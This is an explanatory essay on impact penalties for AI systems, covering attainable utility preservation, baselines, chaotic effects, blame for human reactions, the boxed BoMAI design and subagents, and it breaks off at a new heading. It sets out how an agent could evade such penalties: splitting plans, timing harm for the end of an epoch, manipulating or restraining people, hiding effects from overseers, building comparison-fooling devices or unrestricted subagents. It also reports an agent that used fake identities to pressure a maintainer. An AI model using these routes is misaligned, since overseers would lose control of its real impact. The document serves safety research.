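The stepwise baseline looks at one action at a time, so depending on the formula, an agent may get only a small penalty for a large plan if it divides the plan finely enough. For example, if a measure squares the size of each change, a change of 10 units made in one step gets a penalty of 100. The same change gets a total penalty of 10 if made in ten equal steps, and 1 if made in a hundred. A measure that ignores changes below some threshold is worse, since the agent can stay under the threshold at every step and get no penalty.

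Turner's 2018 formula for AUP avoids this by using absolute values and by starting each comparison where the previous one ended. His example is a plan to open a door, walk across the room and sit down. The penalty for opening the door compares idling for three steps with opening the door and then idling for two. The penalty for walking compares opening the door and idling for two steps with opening the door, walking and idling for one. The penalties must therefore add up to at least the difference between doing nothing and completing the plan. If a plan raises the attainable utility of some goal from 0.1 to 0.9, the penalties for that goal total at least 0.8, however many steps the plan has. Dividing the plan into smaller steps can raise the total but can't lower it.

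The length of the idling comparison matters. A commenter on Turner's proposal imagined an agent that could seize control in 100 steps. It first builds a device that will delay it by one step unless it idles at some point in the plan. The agent then gains control after 101 steps whether it goes straight through or idles once. A comparison that considers one idle step, and then assumes the agent pursues its goals as well as it can, finds no difference at any point in the plan. Turner's longer comparison should find one, because it assumes the agent idles for the rest of the plan in both cases. The device then does nothing, and the agent ends up a step closer to control if it acts first than if it idles throughout.

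Turner himself found a second way for small penalties to go unnoticed. An agent that only looks forward ignores the penalties it has already incurred. Suppose that each press of a button carries a penalty of 0.1 and has an even chance of completing a task worth 1. An agent that considers one press at a time expects 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 from the next press, so it presses. If it fails twenty times in a row, it has accumulated a penalty of 2, twice what the task is worth, but it still expects 0.4 from the next press.

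Turner's answer was to carry past penalties forward. Any plan that involves acting starts with the accumulated penalty subtracted, but a plan to do nothing does not. After four failed presses, a fifth is worth 0.5 − 0.1 − 0.4 = 0, which is no better than stopping. (An agent that planned several presses ahead would keep pressing a little longer.) The total builds up over an epoch, a period much longer than the agent should be planning for, and then resets to zero. Turner's example was a hundred years.

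However, he listed the fact that the epoch ends among the proposal's flaws. The formula captures less of an action's long-term effect as the end approaches, so an agent might delay its most harmful actions until then. As a possible reply, he noted that people can commit to shutting down any AI that sits idle for a long time and then starts acting again, but he left open how much to rely on this.

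### When every action changes the weather

All of this assumes that a good enough simulation could trace an action's effects, but many effects are too small and numerous to trace. On Arbital, Yudkowsky observes that even twitching a thumb exerts a tiny gravitational pull on atoms on the far side of the galaxy. If a designer defines impact as the number of things an action affects, every action has the same, maximum impact, because it affects everything it could ever reach.

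The penalty then subtracts the same amount from every plan except doing nothing. Suppose ordinary work has a reward of 10, openly seizing resources has a reward of 100, and both have an impact of 200. Seizure scores best when λ is below 0.5, and doing nothing scores best when λ is above 0.5, so no value of λ makes ordinary work the best choice.

Arbital adds that this problem could appear late. A weak AI might have a simple model of the world in which most actions leave most things unchanged, and the penalty would work as intended throughout training. Once the AI learned enough physics to see that everything affects everything, the penalty would stop distinguishing between its plans, perhaps after the AI had become too capable to shut down.

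Measuring the size of changes instead of counting them helps less than one might expect, because small differences grow in a chaotic system such as the weather. If anything the AI does will eventually rearrange the atmosphere, then choosing actions that send a hurricane or a lightning strike to a useful place may add little to its penalty, since the air molecules would all have moved anyway.

Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher who collected test cases for impact penalties, describes two problems about an AI that cools a data centre. In the first, the AI can cool the building normally or bring on an ice age, which is more efficient and changes the positions and speeds of air molecules by as much as normal cooling does. An impact measure could tell these apart by using regional averages instead of individual molecules. In the second, nearly anything the AI does will shift some hurricanes,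 but the total number stays about the same. The AI could steer hurricanes onto industrial countries to destroy their ability to emit the greenhouse gases that make the building hard to cool. Counting hurricanes would not reveal this plan, so the measure would have to include where they land, and its designers would have to think of that.

Heavy penalties on chaotic effects can also give an AI a reason to control the systems it would otherwise disturb. Arbital describes an AI that expects several rounds of tasks and uses the first to set up a weather-control system, so that its actions in later rounds will no longer disturb the weather. And if a formula gives very large penalties to very improbable effects, the AI may spend all its effort making them slightly less probable. Avoiding this requires a penalty that grows no faster than the probability shrinks.

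### Counting only what the AI can foresee

The natural response is to count only foreseeable effects. Krakovna points out that people already do this. Taking a different route to work may change which children are eventually born, but nobody holds commuters responsible for that. If people did, no action would count as low-impact.

But this rule may reward an AI for acting through effects that the measure classes as unforeseeable. Krakovna worries that the AI would cause butterfly effects on purpose. Yudkowsky asks whether the rule would allow an AI to release poison into the environment as long as it didn't know who would be hurt.

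Real chaotic systems do limit how far ahead we can predict. In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026), Selz and Craig ran sets of five weather simulations whose starting conditions differed by only a thousandth of the usual uncertainty. In a conventional physics-based model, the differences grew quickly around storms and reached the largest weather patterns after about two weeks. None of the six AI weather models they tested reproduced this in a physically consistent way. Some showed no rapid growth, as if the weather were more predictable than it is. Others showed rapid growth, but it came from numerical noise, and for some of them the result depended on the type of processor.

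If the penalty used the first kind of model for its rollouts, it would measure almost no difference between acting and idling, however large the eventual difference. With the second kind, it would count errors in the computation as impact.

Somebody who forecasts well enough can also make use of chaos. Physics World's *Weather could be controlled by making tiny changes to chaotic system* reports on two scientists in Japan who simulated a simple chaotic system and found that a series of tiny changes could keep it on a chosen course. They hope to prevent tornadoes and downpours this way, but still have to confirm the idea with more realistic models.

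An AI that deliberately uses a small action to send a hurricane to a particular city must be able to foresee the hurricane, which suggests a partial answer to Krakovna's worry. The AI can exploit chaos to avoid the penalty only when the measure relies on a poorer model than the one the AI plans with, such as a fixed list of approved changes. If the same model calculates both the reward and the penalty, the AI cannot plan to use an effect without also being penalized for it. Armstrong and Levinstein's measures work roughly like this, because they compare the AI's own probabilities with the AI on and off. They barely register an accidental disturbance to next month's air pressure in Dhaka, which is equally uncertain either way, but they do register a planned one.

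In the poison case, the measured impact depends on how the formula combines its variables. Suppose the poison will kill about 8,000 of the world's 8 billion people, and nobody can tell which ones. Each person's risk rises by one in a million. The measured impact is one in a million if the formula takes the largest change in any one person's risk, but about 8,000 if it adds the changes together or includes the number of deaths as a variable.

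### Coarser perception, and options instead of states

Krakovna thought the easiest way to stop an AI from exploiting butterfly effects was to restrict its ability to model the consequences of its actions. But this would make the AI less useful, since planning almost anything well requires predicting consequences.

A related idea is to limit the AI to what people can perceive, so that details they don't care about, such as heat and air currents, don't dominate the measure. An AI that cannot perceive individual air molecules would see no difference between two worlds that differ only in where the molecules are. But a poisonous gas in the room is also hard for people to perceive, so this limit would hide some of the things that matter most. Krakovna doubts that anyone can filter out the irrelevant details automatically, which is one of her reasons for thinking that no useful measure can be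 entirely independent of human values.

Her other reply is to preserve options instead of states. In a chaotic world, neither action nor inaction can be undone. Each choice leads to a future whose exact states will never occur in any of the others, so a penalty on lost states would treat every action as a disaster. Chaos affects options much less. "Having an intact vase" is a goal that the AI can achieve in many different futures, whatever the air molecules are doing, and breaking the vase makes it harder to achieve in all of them. Attainable utility measures change by how well the AI can achieve goals like this one.

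How well this works depends on which goals the measure includes. A goal picked at random from all possible goals is likely to reward some particular arrangement of air molecules, which brings back the original problem. Krakovna suggested choosing a broad enough sample of things that people care about and relying on the AI to generalize to the rest. She thought this would be difficult, but probably much easier than teaching an AI human values in full. She also thought the best way to find out whether these problems are fatal was to test impact measures in settings more complex than gridworlds, such as Atari games.

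## Getting a person to break the vase: acting through people

People react to what an AI does, so a designer has to decide whether those reactions count towards the AI's impact. In 2018, shortly before he proposed AUP, Turner argued that either decision gives the AI a bad incentive. If human reactions count, the AI can reduce its penalty by restraining people so that they don't react, which is called clinginess. If they don't count, the AI can avoid the penalty by getting somebody else to do the damage, which is called scapegoating.

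### One vase and two players

Turner described a game between a human and a machine, which here are a person and a robot in a room with a vase. For any pair of plans, one for the person and one for the robot, a simulator lists everything that would happen. The problem is to pick out the effects for which the robot is responsible. Turner assumed that the robot predicts the person and the world perfectly, that designers can identify every agent in the environment, and that side effects come as separate items on a list.

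In the simplest version, each player moves once. Turner's illustration has two buttons, one of which destroys a city for a thousandth of a point of reward. To measure the impact of pressing that button, the robot counts only the effects that would not have happened if it had done nothing. This comparison is called the inaction baseline, and it works well here because nobody has time to react.

In a repeated game, the person sees what the robot does and can respond. Suppose the vase stands beside the person, the robot plays loud music, and the person smashes the vase in annoyance. The vase would be intact if the robot had done nothing, so the inaction baseline counts the break against the robot. Turner objected that this ignores the person's right to change their mind. He therefore changed the comparison world so that the robot does nothing but the person behaves as if they had seen it carry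 out its plan. In that world the person smashes the vase even though no music is playing, so the break appears in both worlds and the robot is not penalized for it.

The altered comparison fails when the robot changes what the person is able to do. In Turner's example, a robot pushes the vase to the left, and the person then decides to break it. If the person could not reach the vase before the push, then in the comparison world they want to break it but can't. The vase survives there, so the robot is penalized for the person's decision.

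His last version applies the stepwise inaction baseline to people. At each step of the robot's plan, it compares a simulation in which the robot takes its next action with one in which the robot stops. In both, the person reacts only to what the robot did before that step. At the first step, only one simulation contains the push, and the person hasn't responded yet, so the robot is penalized only for moving the vase. At the next step, both simulations contain the push and a person who has seen it, so the vase breaks in both and the robot gets no penalty.

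| Comparison world | Who answers for the break if music provokes the person | Who answers if the robot pushes the vase within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Robot idle throughout | robot | robot |
| Robot idle, person reacts as if it had acted | person | robot |
| Step by step | person | person |

Turner added a rule for the case where a robot pushes a vase off a table and catches it. An effect counts toward the penalty only if it also occurs, at the same moment, when the robot carries out its whole plan. Even if a disaster such as an asteroid strike is about to happen, the robot escapes the penalty only for damage that the disaster would do to the same objects, in the same way and at the same time.

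Krakovna suggested treating everything that reacts to the robot the way Turner treated the person, since people are not the only things that react. But this extends the exemption to those things too, so the robot would not be penalised when the conveyor belt later drops the vase.

### What each choice rewards

Suppose a robot earns 10 points for clearing a shelf of vases, and λ is 1. It can move them carefully, with an impact of 2, but people will notice and rearrange the whole room, adding 15 to the impact. Locking the door first has an impact of 4 and prevents the rearranging. If the robot smashed the vases itself, the impact would be 30 and it would score −20 at best. Persuading someone else to smash them takes only a conversation, which has an impact of 1.

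| Plan | Score if human reactions count | Score if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Move the vases carefully | −7 | 8 |
| Lock the door, then move them | 4 | 4 |
| Talk a person into smashing them | −21 | 9 |

The robot locks the door if reactions count and recruits a vandal if they don't.

Turner described two ways a robot could get a person to act for it. A robot that can only communicate with the person can threaten them with something much worse than what it demands, and one that can also act on them physically can coerce them more directly. He did not regard this as a flaw in his formula. He thought impact measures lie on a continuum. At one end, the AI is held responsible for everything that follows from its actions and so has a reason to take away other people's autonomy. At the other, the designer in effect assumes that nobody can corrupt the people around the AI. An AI with good goals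 would remain safe under the step-by-step version, but one with bad goals would stay about as dangerous as before, which is the case impact penalties are meant for.

The inaction baseline has another problem involving people, which Turner raised in the discussion of his proposal. If an expensive AI does nothing, its programmers will probably conclude that the design has failed, change it and restart it. If the new version is similar, it will also simulate what would happen if it did nothing, and it is unclear where this ends. The world used for comparison would probably contain a quite different AI. Comparing one step at a time seems to avoid this problem.

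### Where coercion begins

To show how hard it is to assign responsibility, Turner listed ways a person might cause a small forest fire in California. They could light it in full view or persuade someone else to light it. They could incite someone unintentionally, though perhaps predictably. They could set off a fairly complicated chain of events that convinces someone to light it, or a butterfly effect that ends in a fire. In every case, the fire happens if they act and doesn't if they don't. He suspected that people excuse the later cases because whoever acted could not have foreseen the fire, an excuse that would not apply to a machine with perfect foresight.

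A robot may force somebody to break a vase at gunpoint, or it may do something ordinary, after which somebody decides to break a vase for their own reasons. Turner left open how a formula could distinguish these cases without a judgement about which kinds of influence are acceptable. Penalizing the robot for killing people would be hard to do reliably, and it would leave other forms of coercion untouched. Turner said he had become slightly more pessimistic that a concise answer exists.

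He guessed that a better formula might use something like the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players. It considers every order in which the players could join and averages what each one adds. Neither the robot nor the person breaks the out-of-reach vase alone, so each gets half the blame. But the robot gets half whether it held a gun to the person's head or moved the vase to dust the shelf.

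Splitting the blame would not remove the bad incentives from the example either. The plan to recruit a vandal would fall from 9 points to −6, but half of the rearranging would also count, so moving the vases carefully would score 0.5 and the robot would still lock the door, which scores 4.

### Whether counting reactions means restraining people

Krakovna doubted that counting human reactions would lead an AI to restrain people. Holding people still is a large effect, so the penalty might deter it, and the AI might instead learn to avoid undue influence on people. The example above partly supports her, because the robot locks the door only while doing so has a measured impact below 8, and above that it does nothing. Whether clinginess appears therefore depends on whether the measure counts restraining people as a large change.

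She thought the real trade-off might be between offsetting, which the inaction baseline can encourage, and manipulation, which the stepwise baseline permits. She wondered whether combining the two baselines could avoid both problems.

Turner replied that he didn't know how to count "stopping humans from having effects" as an effect without creating a strong incentive to offset. He suggested penalizing the AI for how far events at each moment depart from what would have happened without it. Krakovna objected with the asteroid example. If the AI deflects the asteroid, everything people do afterwards counts as a departure, because without the AI they would all be dead. The AI would then have an incentive to offset the rescue, as in the cancer case, but the offsetting would affect everyone.

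### Steering the programmers

An AI that expects several tasks has a further reason to influence people, because its programmers choose what it does next. Suppose it earns 10 points per task and λ is 1. The programmers are deciding between a cancer cure with a measured impact of 8 and a filing job with an impact of 1. The cure is worth 2 points to the AI and the filing job 9, so it gains 7 by persuading them to choose the filing job.

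Under the stepwise baseline, the programmers' decision counts as a human reaction, so the AI isn't penalized for it. The inaction baseline is not much help, because a world without the cure is closer to the world where the AI did nothing. The programmers might lose a valuable project without knowing why. The AI would also prefer tasks whose harm the formula doesn't count, and those could be much worse than filing.

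Turner noticed a related incentive in AUP. An AI that people shut down can no longer achieve anything, so a penalty on changes in its abilities discourages it from altering the chance of a shutdown. If designers commit to shutting it down only after they see bad behaviour, it has a strong reason to keep their approval. Turner counted this as an advantage and thought it might make the AI somewhat aware of human values. But he also wrote that such an AI would cause any small bad effects only when practically sure that nobody would find out. This gives the AI a reason to control what its overseers know.

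### How far present systems can move people

Scapegoating matters only if an AI can get people to do things. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured this in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was human. The researchers compared the result with the effect of a non-political chat.

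| Persuader | Number | Preparation | Shift in agreement (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 132 | none | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | a week's notice of the issues | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | about 13 earlier conversations | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | about 8 more hours, studying the AI | 9.7 |
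| AI models | 6 | instructions to persuade with information | about 13 |

The debaters chose the issues, and the best of them could win £1,000. Among participants who had opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of human persuaders.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. An AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence over the control group. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years raised it by about 7 pence.

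The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. When the researchers made it write messages as short and slow as the debaters' own, it did no better than the coached debaters. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation when unrestricted and 12 when slowed down. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants mostly could not tell when a persuader's claims were false.

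This makes Turner's open question harder. Without needing threats, the AI worked mainly by telling people many things, which most of us would call ordinary influence. A penalty only on coercion would not have applied.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect on donations was no longer detectable. This fading limits what an AI could do to public opinion with one conversation per person. It offers less protection against scapegoating, where one person may have to act only once, within minutes. On the other hand, the participants were paid volunteers with a pound at stake, and nobody asked them to do anything they thought was wrong.

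In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed in its *Incident Report* that an AI agent in a cybersecurity test had used fake identities to pressure a software maintainer, who refused to comply. Neither Hackenburg and colleagues nor AISI reported that the systems were under an impact penalty, so their findings help show whether an AI could work through people, but not whether a penalty would push it to.

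### A penalty that assigns no blame

Turner came to think that the trade-off arises from measuring effects on the world. A penalty on those effects has to attribute them to someone, and an AI can exploit this by getting a person to cause them. AUP measures changes in what the AI itself could achieve, so it doesn't need to determine who did something. Turner argued that scapegoating is possible only when a method explicitly assigns credit and singles out some things in the world as agents.

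Suppose one of the goals in the measure is having an intact vase. The AI loses the ability to achieve this goal whether it smashes the vase itself or frightens a person into doing so. The penalty is the same either way, provided the comparison extends far enough into the future to include the person's response.

This handles scapegoating better than clinginess. People's reactions may affect what the AI can do, for instance by giving it more resources or taking some away, and those changes count toward the penalty. Turner accepted that an AI might therefore plan in advance to constrain people's reactions as much as it could. He thought the problem would be smaller if the AI's goals did not depend on the details of the world, but that eliminating it would take intent verification or an improved successor.

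### Ending the episode when the door opens

Another approach removes the AI's reason to use people outside, so no formula has to detect whether it does. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) proposes an agent called BoMAI, short for Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence. It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It can only print text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door moves, and the agent gets 0 for any remaining steps.

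BoMAI maximizes only the reward of the current episode. It can affect the outside world only through the operator, and its rewards for the episode are final by the time the operator leaves. Sending the operator out to do something therefore wouldn't increase those rewards. Steering the operator towards an easier task next time wouldn't help either, because BoMAI doesn't maximize the next episode's rewards. The design contains no measure of impact for an optimizer to get around.

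The agent also has to believe all this. According to *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), a later paper on BoMAI, a sufficiently advanced agent would infer that there is an outside world without ever observing it. Cohen and colleagues worried that the agent might come to think that its real reward is the number stored in the computer's memory. It could then trick the operator into starting a process in the outside world that later changes the number.

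Their remedy is to make the agent favour models of the world that need little memory during an episode. A model in which the outside world stands still while the door is shut should need less memory than one that keeps track of it. They proved that if this preference is strong enough, the agent will very probably end up using only models in which its rewards don't depend on the outside effects of its actions. The proof assumes that accurate models without this property always need more memory than the true model. As initial evidence, they found that memory use rose with the size of the environment among the better agents on a public leaderboard.

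The result describes the agent's long-run behavior. For the period before that, the paper gives only an informal argument that the agent would learn early on that an open door means no more reward, well before it knew enough about the outside to make elaborate plans there. Nobody could build BoMAI as specified, because it would have to simulate the entire world alongside many alternatives.

Inside the room, the agent can still influence the operator. BoMAI gains by being convincing, and being correct helps it only as far as the operator can tell the difference. Cohen and colleagues considered this a safe kind of failure, because people can discover a faulty answer and try again. For example, a team could use the next episode to ask for the best argument against a proposal. The persuasion experiments suggest that faulty answers may be hard to discover, since debaters who had spent hours studying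 the AI still could not match it, and listeners rarely noticed false claims. An operator with weeks to check an answer would presumably do better than a volunteer with 14 minutes.

They took blackmail more seriously. BoMAI could threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator gave it a high reward, and it would have no reason to call off the threat afterwards. They answer that BoMAI can act outside only through the operator, who can defeat the threat by going home and doing nothing.

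That works when the operator knows what the agent is trying to make them do. It doesn't help an operator who leaves with a plan they believe in, such as a convincing but dangerous drug design. BoMAI would have no incentive to make the drug harmful or to prevent harm, because patients would take it after the episode ends.

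## The robot that builds a second robot: subagents against attainable utility preservation

AUP measures only what the AI itself could go on to achieve, so it doesn't need to work out who caused what. But an AI might be able to let something else hold power on its behalf. Turner argued in 2018 that an AI would have about as much measured impact by building a powerful successor as by becoming powerful itself. Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures*, a 2020 series of posts, describes a robot that escapes most of the penalty by building a second robot, or subagent.

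### How AUP measures impact

AUP compares each action with doing nothing. In Turner's first version, leaving aside how far ahead it looks, the formula is:

penalty(*a*) = the sum, over all goals *u*, of w(*u*) × |Q*u*(*a*) − Q*u*(∅)|

- *a* is the action that the AI is considering, and ∅ is the action of doing nothing.
- *u* is a goal, meaning a rule that gives any course of events a score from 0 to 1. The goals in the sum are called auxiliary goals, and they need not have anything to do with the AI's task.
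- Q*u*(*a*) is the attainable utility for *u*. It is the score the AI could expect if it took action *a* now and then pursued *u* as well as possible for a set number of steps.
- w(*u*) is the weight of the goal. Turner's sum covers every goal that a computer program can express, and the weight halves with each extra bit of program length, so simple goals count most.
- The vertical bars mean that a gain in ability counts as much as a loss.

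A later paper by Turner and his co-authors drops the weights and adds up the differences over a chosen list of goals.

To set λ, Turner imagined a device that uses a tiny amount of energy to make one paperclip. The penalty for using the device is the unit of impact, and designers choose N, the number of units the AI is allowed. λ is 1 divided by the product of N and the unit. Turner wanted designers to start with a small N and raise it slowly, stopping as soon as the AI became useful.

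In his example, a robot stands beside a bucket of paint and a closet with a one-way door. Its task is to get paint on the floor, λ is 2, and four auxiliary goals each have a weight of a quarter.

| Auxiliary goal | Attainable utility after idling | After tipping the paint | After entering the closet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paint on the floor | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| No paint on the floor | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Robot in the closet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
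| Robot outside the closet | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Penalty** | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| **Score** | 0 | 0.5 | −1 |

The robot tips the paint and then does nothing more. In another of Turner's examples, the penalty comes from a gain in ability. A robot believes that a person is 95% likely to switch it off, which would leave it unable to achieve anything. Disabling the switch would raise its prospects for every goal from 0.05 to 1. With λ at 2, the penalty is 1.9, more than any task can be worth.

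### No free attainable utility

By Turner's first theorem about AUP, an action that changes how well the AI could achieve its own goal, compared with doing nothing, also changes how well the AI could achieve at least one other goal.

In his proof, a goal scores the AI's history of actions and observations. An action that improves the AI's prospects must make some high-scoring observation more likely, and another goal will also score that observation highly. One commenter found this unclear, because the action could also make observations that are bad for the second goal more likely. The commenter offered a simpler proof, using a goal that gives 1 to every history in which the AI performs the action and 0 to every history in which it idles instead. The action changes the AI's prospects for that goal.

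Turner concluded that an AI could not fully avoid the penalty. He thought an AI can improve its position in only two ways, both of which change its attainable utilities. It can spend resources on its own goal, which leaves fewer for other goals, or gain abilities that are useful for almost any goal.

The commenter's proof also shows how little the theorem guarantees. It works for any action other than idling, harmless or catastrophic, so it doesn't establish how large the penalty is. The affected goal might take a long program to express, and a goal whose program is 50 bits longer than another's has less than a quadrillionth of its weight. If designers use a short list of goals, the affected goal may not be on it, and the penalty can be zero.

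Turner acknowledged that the theorem alone did not show that harmful actions would receive a meaningful penalty. He added an informal argument that an action with a large impact, in a sense that doesn't depend on human values, must affect how well a great many simple goals can be achieved.

### Machines that interfere with the comparison

AUP depends on simulations of what would happen if the AI did something else, such as idling or pursuing another goal. An AI could build a machine that behaves differently in those simulations than in reality. Turner's list of known problems included a device that detects which goal the AI is pursuing. If the AI pursued an auxiliary goal, the device would show it whatever observations kept its attainable utility for that goal at the old level. The AI would then be free to pursue its real goal.

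The commenter's device that delays an AI by one step unless it idles works on the same principle, making acting and idling look equally good at every step of a seizure of power. The discussion under Turner's proposal also includes a version that works only 99% of the time, so that every step towards control would bring the AI slightly closer to its own goal. This was a response to intent verification, Turner's rule against actions that don't advance that goal. A seizure that takes 100 steps would then have an immediate penalty of about two ordinary steps, with 100 × 0.01 for the plan and 0.99 for the device.

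Turner's longer comparison, in which the AI idles for the rest of the plan, still catches this. The commenter therefore proposed a second device that waits for a long idle period and then undoes everything the AI has done since building it. The longer comparison always includes such a period, so the device cleans up in the simulated futures, and the penalty covers only what the device cannot undo. In reality the AI keeps acting, so the device does nothing.

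Turner replied that the cleanup would use energy and have an impact, and that a machine able to do it would be useful for almost any goal, so the AI would receive a penalty for building it. The commenter answered that the machine could save energy that people would otherwise waste, and could destroy itself if anyone tried to use it for another purpose. For an advanced AI, building the machine might be as easy as starting a copy of itself with a different goal.

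They also disagreed about whether intent verification would rule out such devices. If seizing control is the best first step towards the AI's goal, most other actions only delay that goal, so the rule would forbid nearly everything except seizing control. Turner accepted that the rule would block some harmless actions and thought designers could loosen it. Another reader replied that even if a measure blocked every bad plan, all the difficulty might still lie in making it lenient enough to be useful.

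In an older example from Armstrong and Levinstein, two AIs aim a laser. Each works out one coordinate and counts its impact only in worlds where the other is off. According to a later post, *high impact from low impact continued*, this design has a critical flaw, because giving the right coordinate is only one way to do the job. Either AI could also build an agent that behaves well if the other AI is off and does anything at all if it is on. Since the other AI is in fact on, the agent has no restrictions, but the penalty covers only the worlds in which it is harmless.

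A backup AI can make a dangerous AI look harmless. One reader of a proposal for reduced-impact AI considered a case where the designers plan to switch on a replacement if the first AI stays off. If both AIs would destroy the world, it is destroyed whether or not the first AI is switched on, so each AI's measured impact is low, provided that the destroyed worlds look much alike.

### Two buttons and two corridors

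*Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* brings Armstrong's arguments together in one gridworld. Each turn, a robot can move one square horizontally or vertically, handle objects in the eight squares around it, speak, or do nothing. Three parts beside it fit together to make a subagent with the same abilities.

The robot earns a reward of 1 the first time any robot steps on a blue button in the east. Each turn of delay multiplies this reward by a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1. The penalty has a single auxiliary goal, R, which gives a reward of 1 the first time any robot steps on a red button. Armstrong uses the red button to stand for power, and suggests imagining that a robot lingering near it has a small chance of escaping into the outside world.

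If the red button is *d* turns away and there is no subagent, the robot's best way to pursue R is to walk there, so its attainable utility for R is γ to the power *d*. The button starts 8 turns away, so if γ = 0.9, for example, the attainable utility is 0.43. It would be 0.48 at 7 turns away and 0.9 at 1 turn away.

### Building the subagent without a penalty

Armstrong started with the stepwise inaction baseline. The robot first builds the subagent without legs. It then loads a program that makes the subagent do nothing for two turns and after that do whatever the robot wants. Last, it attaches the legs and switches the subagent on.

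| Robot's move | Quickest way for the robot to press red after the move | Quickest way if it had idled instead | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembles the body | walk, 8 turns | walk, 8 turns | 0 |
| Loads the program | walk, 8 turns | walk, 8 turns | 0 |
| Attaches the legs and switches it on | walk, 8 turns | walk, 8 turns | 0 |
| Does nothing from then on | same world | same world | 0 |

The robot never leaves its place, so it is always 8 turns from the red button. The subagent moves no faster than the robot, and with a two-turn pause it can't get there first or block the way. Armstrong checked the case where the red button is right next to both of them. The robot needs at least one turn to finish the subagent, which needs another to reach the button, and the robot can walk there itself in two.

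After that the robot idles forever. Under the stepwise baseline, an idle turn always has a penalty of zero, because the actual world and the comparison world are the same. Two turns later the subagent has no restrictions, and nothing it does can lead to a penalty.

Armstrong's general method is to program the subagent so that, if the robot pursued R, the subagent would help or hinder it just enough to keep the robot's prospects of achieving R at their previous level. Once the robot is clearly not pursuing R, the subagent can do anything.

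An *Appendix* to the series shows how much power a subagent could gain this way. The robot is in a very long corridor lined with alcoves, and any robot that touches the glowing square in an alcove can teleport from then on. The red button can be reached only by teleporting, and pressing it is worth a large number, Ω. The robot starts two moves from an alcove. If Ω is 100 and γ is 0.9, a move closer has a penalty of 8.1 and a move away has a penalty of 7.3. The blue button is worth at most 1, which is less than either penalty, so the robot zigzags along the corridor, always two moves from the nearest alcove.

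When spare parts are within reach, the robot builds a subagent and then idles. The subagent walks straight into an alcove and teleports to the blue button. This plan is better whenever the walk would take at least three turns longer than building the subagent.

The subagent can even take the first robot apart. If the penalty counts only gains in ability, dismantling the robot incurs no penalty. If it also counts losses, the subagent can first commit to teleporting to the red button within two turns of being asked. The robot never asks, but because it could, its attainable utility stays the same.

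### When a rollout catches the subagent

A reader of *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, a related post, objected that a stepwise baseline without rollouts misses every delayed effect. The example of the vase on the conveyor belt shows this problem even when there is no subagent, so a fair test has to include rollouts.

Armstrong considered rollouts in which the robot follows a fixed policy for a number of turns, and gave the subagent a program to defeat them. The subagent preserves the robot's ability to press the red button while the robot follows that policy, and acts without this restriction as soon as the robot departs from it.

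In every simulated future, the robot follows the policy, so the subagent behaves well and the measure shows no difference. In reality the robot idles, so the subagent is no longer constrained once the policy would have called for anything else.

This trick fails when the rollout policy is to do nothing, as in the inaction rollouts of Krakovna and colleagues. The robot's real behaviour then matches the simulated behaviour, so the subagent never receives the signal that frees it. Armstrong concluded that designers should use the same policy for the comparison world and the rollouts. For a robot that idles after building the subagent, he treated the stepwise baseline with inaction rollouts as equivalent to the inaction baseline from the moment the subagent exists. One reader objected that the stepwise comparison restarts at each step. Armstrong replied that this makes no difference if the robot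 only idles from then on.

### The inaction baseline and gains in power

The inaction baseline limits the subagent more. If the robot does nothing from the start, nothing happens in this world, so the baseline value of R is always 0.43. Armstrong first considered a penalty that counts only gains. This penalty is zero whenever the robot is at least 8 turns from the red button.

Two corridors lead to the blue button. The short one takes 9 turns and passes close to the red button, and the winding one takes 28 turns and stays away from it. With a high enough λ, the robot on its own takes the winding corridor and receives a reward of 0.9 to the power 28, or about 0.05. If it sends a subagent down the short corridor instead, the reward is about 0.39, further discounted for the time spent building the subagent. The robot therefore does better with a subagent if building it takes fewer than 19 turns.

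When the subagent is one square from the red button, its own attainable utility for R would be 0.9, because it could press the button on its next move. But the penalty depends on the first robot's attainable utility. That robot is still 8 turns from the button, so its value stays at 0.43 and the measured gain is zero.

In a variation, Armstrong removed a one-way door near the blue button. The last part of the winding corridor then brings the robot within 8 turns of the red button, so every route to the blue button incurs a penalty. Building a subagent and staying put still incurs no penalty, so this can be the plan with the lowest measured impact.

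The robot does have to give up control of the subagent. If the subagent would obey when the robot shouted "go south", the robot could get the red button pressed in one turn, and its value for R would rise to 0.9. So the robot should fix the subagent's program as early as possible and make it hard to change.

The subagent also has to avoid pressing the red button. If the button lies in the middle of the short corridor, where any robot going that way steps on it, the subagent has to go the long way round. Otherwise, the first robot's best way of pursuing R would be to wait for the subagent to reach the button, so its attainable utility for R would rise towards 1 as the subagent approached.

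Armstrong describes this as a change from "don't have the power to do it" to "don't do it". He illustrates the difference with a goal that gives reward only if a robot stays on the red button for an odd number of turns. The subagent can cross the button by pausing there for one extra turn, but the robot can't, because the penalty is calculated as if the robot would pursue the goal and so would not take the extra turn. For the subagent, AUP becomes something like the "twenty billion questions" measure, which limits changes in the world but not abilities.

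### Counting the subagent's own power

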